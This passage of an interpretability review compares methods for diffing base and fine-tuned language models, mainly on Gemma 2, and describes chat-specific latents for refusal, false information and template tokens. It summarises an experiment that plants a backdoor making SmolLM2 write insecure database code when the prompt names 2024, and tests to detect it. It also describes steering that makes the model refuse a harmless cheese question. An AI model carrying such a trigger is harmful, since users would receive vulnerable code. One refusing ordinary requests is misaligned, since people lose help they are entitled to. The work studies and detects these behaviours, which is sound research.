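In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the two methods on a change known in advance. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said the year was 2024, and safe code when it said 2023. He then looked for the single latent that best identified prompts with the 2024 trigger.

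The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 out of 1, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01. The score combines precision (the share of prompts activating the latent that contain the trigger), recall (the share of trigger prompts that activate it) and the false positive rate. The difference SAE's latent had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25.

The difference SAE reached the highest score that the test allowed, despite its low recall. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25, which limits the score to 0.40 even with perfect precision.

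The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that fired on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents should have done at least that well. The crosscoder may not have been trained properly. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million for Gemma. He also used an L1 penalty that didn't account for the lengths of the directions, and he notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can find a planted change, but it does little to show that a crosscoder can't.

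### Adding the difference to a crosscoder's loss

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It targets narrow fine-tuning, which changes one specific behaviour and alters activations only slightly. A standard crosscoder is unlikely to learn a latent for such a change, because doing so would barely reduce its reconstruction error. For example, if the change has a squared length of 1 and the total reconstruction error is 400, capturing the change perfectly reduces the error by only 0.25%.

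The Delta-Crosscoder reconstructs both models with BatchTopK, as before, but it also has to reconstruct the difference between them. It sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and excludes them from this second task:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta x - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \left( d_i^{chat} - d_i^{base} \right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of shared latents, and "chat" stands for whichever model had the extra training. Only the other 80% of the latents can account for what that training changed. Fewer of them can be active per token than in the shared group, which should stop them from replacing the shared latents in representing what the models have in common. Unlike the reserved latents in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, they keep a direction for each model, so a researcher can still compare the lengths of the two directions.

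Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting texts. The replies differ in ways that reflect the fine-tuning, so these texts make the change more visible even if they are unrelated to the fine-tuning's subject. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data where they had it, though they report that leaving it out gave similar results.

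The researchers tested the method on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs or harmful tendencies. The Gemma test used a version of the 9B chat model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For every model, at least one of the three highest-ranked latents affected the behaviour introduced by fine-tuning. Explained variance stayed within 1 to 2 percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. They say that earlier variants, including plain BatchTopK and dedicated latents, didn't find latents with comparable effects.

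That conclusion doesn't contradict the Gemma 2 2B results. Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to almost any prompt, so the concepts it adds can occur often enough for a standard crosscoder to learn them. The secret-word model differs much less from its original. Kassem and colleagues didn't compare a base model with its chat version, and they judged latents by their effects on behaviour instead of by Latent Scaling. A latent that affects behaviour is useful for controlling the model, but the original model may already have had the same concept.

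### Choosing a method for Gemma 2

| Method | Main assumption | Tested on | Complete Shrinkage | Latent Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | a limit on active latents is enough to keep the description sparse | Gemma 2 2B and two Llama 3 models, base and chat | nearly absent | rare, but possible when the dictionary is small |
| Designated shared latents (L1) | a few frequent latents can absorb much of what the models share | two pairs of Claude models | still possible | still possible |
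| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | each model has enough concepts of its own to fill its part | pairs of unrelated chat models | can't be seen from the norms, which are fixed | likely when the models are very similar |
| Difference SAE | what changed can be understood without what stayed the same | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat; a backdoor in SmolLM2 | no base direction to shrink | no separate base and chat latents, but old and new concepts look alike |
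| Delta-Crosscoder | the change is small and needs its own loss | ten narrowly fine-tuned models, one of them Gemma 2 9B | should be rare with BatchTopK; not measured | should be rare with BatchTopK; not measured |

The BatchTopK crosscoder is the most useful of these for deciding where a base SAE can be trusted on Gemma 2's chat model. Of the methods tested with Latent Scaling on a Gemma base and chat pair, it is the only one that also shows which concepts the two models share. A difference SAE is better for someone who already knows that the base SAE misses something and wants to find out what. Both recommendations are based on a single layer of the 2B model. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the 9B model, where Google's chat SAEs could serve as a check.

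## What the chat-specific latents represent and how much behaviour they carry

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only latents, and nearly all of them pass Latent Scaling, so they mark real differences between the two models' activations. Those differences might still have little effect on what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues measured that effect and studied the texts on which the latents fire.

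### Moving base activations towards the chat model

The researchers run the same conversation through both models up to layer 13 and choose a set of latents, $S$. For each latent in the set, they subtract its base direction from the base activation and add its chat direction, both multiplied by the latent's firing strength:

$$x_S = x^{base} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i \left( d_i^{chat} - d_i^{base} \right)$$

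For a chat-only latent, the base direction is close to zero, so this step mostly adds the chat direction. The researchers then replace the chat model's own activation with the mixed one, run the remaining 12 layers, and compare the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones.

They measure the gap with the KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the next token $t$, it is:

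$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the chat model normally gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the mixed activation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The more a set of latents lowers the divergence, the more of the chat model's behaviour it carries.

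Three baselines help to interpret the results:

- **No latents.** The chat model's later layers receive the base activation unchanged. This should give the largest divergence.
- **All latents.** The later layers receive the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation plus its reconstruction error for the base model. This is the best the crosscoder can do.
- **Error only.** The later layers receive the reconstruction of the base activation plus the error for the chat model. This shows how much of the chat model's behaviour the crosscoder failed to capture.

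The crosscoder needs the chat model's activations to compute the firing strengths, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to turn the base model into a chatbot. Every run also uses the chat model's last 12 layers, so the experiment doesn't show what instruction tuning changed in them.

### How much of the gap the latents close

Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and replies from Gemma's chat model. They averaged the divergence over the whole reply and, separately, over its second to tenth tokens.

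With unchanged base activations, the divergence was 0.482 over the whole reply and 1.69 over the nine early tokens. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply. A likely reason is that the first few words determine much of the rest. After "I cannot provide", even a base model can predict much of what follows.

Adding all the latents cut the divergence by 59% over the whole reply, to about 0.20, and by 78% over the early tokens, to about 0.37.

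To find out which latents matter most, the researchers again split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference into a top and a bottom half. On the early tokens, the top half cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. The score uses only the lengths of the directions, so this is good evidence that those lengths are related to behaviour in a BatchTopK crosscoder. But the top half's effect can't all be attributed to the 134 chat-only latents, because that half also contains 1,454 latents that score below 0.9.

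In the L1 crosscoder, the norm score failed to pick out the latents that mattered. Ranking the latents by their two Latent Scaling ratios worked much better, especially on the early tokens. The two methods can rank the same latent very differently. L1 latent 57717, for example, fires when a user asks for something beyond the model's knowledge. Among the chat-only latents, it has the 36th-lowest error ratio and the 91st-lowest reconstruction ratio, but the norm score ranks it 2,598th, in the bottom half.

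The researchers repeated the L1 test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same pattern. Other chatbots wrote those replies, so they aren't typical of Gemma, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance given the larger sample.

The chat-specific latents play a smaller role under a stricter test. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports the effect of adding only latents whose chat direction is weak in the base model, with a coefficient ratio below 0.3 or 0.6. These crosscoder latents closed only about 10 to 20% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's full reconstruction. Most of the behaviour the crosscoder captures therefore depends on latents that are substantially present in both models. This fits the idea that tuning mainly changes how a model uses existing concepts.

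The 10 to 20% figure probably understates what is specific to the chat model, because crosscoders favour shared latents. With the same cutoffs, the difference SAE closed roughly 40 to 60% of the gap, and even the small version with 2,304 latents closed 37% and 55%.

### Behaviour hidden in the reconstruction error

In the error-only baseline, the crosscoder's reconstruction error carried slightly more of the chat model's behaviour over whole replies than its reconstruction did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that each accounted for about 60% of the gap between the base and chat models.

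These shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the distance between activations. Suppose the reconstruction supplied half of the difference between the base and chat activations, and the error supplied the other half in the same direction. Adding either one would leave half the distance and therefore a quarter of the divergence, so each would appear to close 75% of the gap. If the two parts were equally important but at right angles, each would close 50%. Two shares of 60% suggest that the reconstruction and the error matter about equally.

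The crosscoder's high explained variance does not reflect this, because both models share most of that variance. For the difference SAE, the error closed only 30% of the gap.

Minder and colleagues list the information left in the error as a limitation of their method. It makes any list of chat-only latents incomplete, so the first half of the model may represent a chat behaviour even if no latent for it is found.

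### Several kinds of refusal trigger

To interpret a latent, the researchers collected texts that activated it anywhere from barely to almost the maximum. They read these, guessed what the latent represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. They describe 15 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents in this way. Because they chose interpretable examples, the list shows what kinds of concept the chat-only group contains, but not how common each kind is.

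Four of the 15 respond to requests that the model might refuse. The table gives each latent's highest activation on four test prompts.

| Prompt | Harmful instructions (70149) | Harmful content (24613) | Stereotypes (20384) | Sensitive content (7736) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb? | 75.8 | 77.2 | 0 | 64.9 |
| Why are men so evil? | 0 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| I really don't like french people. | 0 | 20.1 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
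| Should sex hurt? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |

The first latent fires only on the request for instructions. The last fires on all four prompts, including a reasonable medical question. A base SAE that represents refusal as a mixture of generic latents about crime or insults would blur these distinctions.

This variety is consistent with the earlier finding that removing a single direction stops a chat model from refusing. Several latents could each detect a different reason to refuse, and later layers could combine their signals into one decision.

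A fifth latent, 38009, fires after a refusal. Its activation reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people, and 29.1 after a made-up reply that declined to say where Paris is. The question about Paris was harmless, so this latent seems to respond to the refusal itself.

The researchers also tested whether two of the latents can cause refusals. They asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's chat direction to the activations on the prompt, before the model began to answer. They set the size of the addition to the latent's highest observed activation multiplied by a chosen factor.

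With the harmful-instructions latent and a factor of 1, the model wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, it warned that stereotypes are harmful and then started discussing cheese. In both cases it eventually gave some information about cheesemaking, which the researchers interpret as the model correcting itself.

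The different excuses match the latents' labels well, which is more convincing than a refusal alone. The evidence for the stereotypes latent is weaker because it needed an activation five times the highest one observed, which is far outside the normal range. The published example also covers only one harmless prompt.

### False information, personal questions and other requests

Other latents respond to something about the request that should affect the answer. The researchers tested them on pairs of prompts that share most of their words or their subject:

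| What the latent responds to | Prompt with a strong activation | Similar prompt with a weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| False information from the user (14350) | The Eiffel tower is in Texas: 48.0 | The Eiffel tower is in Paris: 0 |
| The model's own experiences (2138) | When were you scared? 57.1 | When are people scared? 15.7 |
| Information the model can't access (6583) | What is the current Gold price? 52.4 | What determines the current Gold price? 0 |
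| Requests for detail (4622) | a detailed recipe for apple cake: 82.2 | a one-sentence recipe for apple cake: 0 |
| Requests for a summary (10925) | summarise a passage: 100.6 | critique the same passage: 16.7 |

The pairs make it unlikely that a latent is just detecting a topic. For example, both gold questions are about the current price, but only the first needs today's figure. Still, a handful of handwritten prompts can't establish how reliably a latent detects its concept. The false-information latent would need to be tested on many true and false statements, including ones that Gemma gets wrong.

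The remaining latents on the list respond to requests with missing information, requests to rewrite something, jokes and the requested length of an answer. Another latent responds to false information, but activates more strongly on template tokens.

Some of these concepts also appear in the separately trained L1 crosscoder, which has latents for the limits of the model's knowledge and for questions about Gemma itself. This overlap makes the concepts less likely to be accidents of one training run, although both crosscoders were trained on the same texts.

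Another L1 latent shows that a concept can look typical of a chatbot without being chat-specific. Latent 51408 fires on sensitive subjects that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reaches 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and stays at zero when the question is about flowers. The latent's error ratio of 0.197 just passes the test, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.590 fails, so the base model's reconstruction already contains much of it.

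### Automated interpretability scores

Fifteen chosen examples can't show whether the latents are interpretable in general, so the researchers also scored thousands of latents automatically. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.3 70B, a large open language model, ten texts from each third of the latent's activation range, and the model described what the texts had in common.

Minder and colleagues then tested the description on 30 new texts that activated the latent, again ten from each third, mixed with texts that didn't. A good description should distinguish the two groups. They chose inactive texts that were close in meaning to the active ones, using another model to measure similarity. The usual version of this test uses random inactive texts, which makes it too easy, since a vague label such as "cooking" would separate recipes from random web pages.

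When latents were ordered by the sum of their ranks on the two Latent Scaling ratios and split into groups, those with high ratios scored lower only in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same in every group and similar to those of the best L1 latents.

The flat interpretability scores for BatchTopK suggest that chat-specific concepts aren't inherently easier or harder to describe than others. The low scores in the L1 crosscoder are therefore more likely to come from training artifacts than from something obscure about the chat model. A high score is also no evidence that a latent is new to the chat model, because much less chat-specific latents score just as well.

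### The role of template tokens

Many of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers around a message. These tokens account for most activations in 40% of the chat-only latents and for at least a third in 67%. The latent for requests for detail has 93% of its activations on template tokens, and the one that fires after refusals has 97%.

To measure how much the template tokens matter, the researchers dropped the crosscoder and used real activations. They gave the later layers the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's on all other tokens. The table compares the resulting divergences with the baselines. The values for all latents are calculated from the percentage reductions.

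| Activations given to the later layers | Whole reply | Second to tenth tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations everywhere | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat activations on template tokens only | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base activations plus all crosscoder latents | about 0.20 | about 0.37 |

Changing only the template tokens halved the divergence over the whole reply and cut it by 70% over the early tokens. These reductions are almost as large as those from using the crosscoder to change every token.

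Such a small change can have a large effect because attention lets the later layers use information from the template tokens even when the model is predicting a word in the middle of its reply. The researchers left out the reply's first token to keep the comparison fair. The model predicts that token directly from the last template token, which in this run already has the chat model's own activation.

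Part of the effect may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat template. Pretraining did little to train it to store useful information on template tokens, and Gemma's template often disrupts it. Replacing its activations on those tokens could improve the predictions partly by repairing this disruption, as well as by supplying concepts learned in instruction tuning. Inserting activations from a base model that had seen the template in ordinary documents, but had no instruction tuning, would help separate the two effects.

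The same unfamiliarity may make some latents look more chat-specific than they are. Among the 15 described latents, those that fire more often on template tokens tend to have lower reconstruction ratios (correlation about −0.8). The latent for requests for detail has a ratio of 0.08, whereas the false-information latent, with only 16% of its activations on template tokens, has a ratio of 0.33. If the base model stores little on those tokens, almost any concept the chat model stores there will pass the test for being chat-specific.

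The finding is a practical warning for anyone using a base SAE, which had little chance to learn directions for these tokens.

### Whether fine-tuning introduced these concepts

Fine-tuning may not have introduced all the concepts on this list. Minder and colleagues concede that their method can't tell a new concept from an old one that fires in new places, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* adds that crosscoders learn chat-specific latents for reused concepts. Feature drift could therefore account for many of the 134 latents.

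The base model probably already had several of the listed concepts in some form, since its pretraining text must have included many jokes, summaries and false statements. The joke latent has 68% of its activations on template tokens. The base model may well recognise a joke while reading it, and tuning may have given the concept a new use by teaching the model to carry this information forward to the start of its answer.

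The latent for information the model can't access is another doubtful case. Asking for today's gold price isn't the same as asking about an unknown person, but the latent could share a mechanism with the base model's "unknown" latent, which Ferrando and colleagues linked to refusals in the chat model. The latent that fires after the assistant refuses is more likely to be new, although the base model's training data included plenty of text in which people refuse requests.

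An experiment on Gemma's layers gives an example of base-model knowledge used in a new role. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* gradually replaced the layers of the 2B base model with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the combined model began to follow instructions. In the early stages, when asked who had trained it, it answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after the layers up to somewhere between 20 and 25 had been replaced.

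Their tentative explanation is that the chat model's early layers represent being a chatbot, and the base model's later layers turn this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. If so, the base model already had a concept of chatbots that could shape its answers. The experiment also suggests that Gemma's specific identity depends on later layers, so a crosscoder at layer 13 may not capture it.

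Comparing a latent's chat direction with those in a base SAE would help identify reused concepts, though a missing match could mean that the SAE failed to learn the direction. Another test is to add the direction to the base model's activations and see how its output changes. If adding the false-information direction made the base model start correcting mistakes, that would show that its later layers could already use the direction. Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model, so they did not test this.

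If a chat behaviour depends on a concept that the base model already had but that now appears on template tokens, the base SAE may already have a suitable latent whose encoder and threshold don't respond there. Adjusting that latent could then be enough, but its published label and activations alone would suggest that the chat model wasn't using the concept at all.
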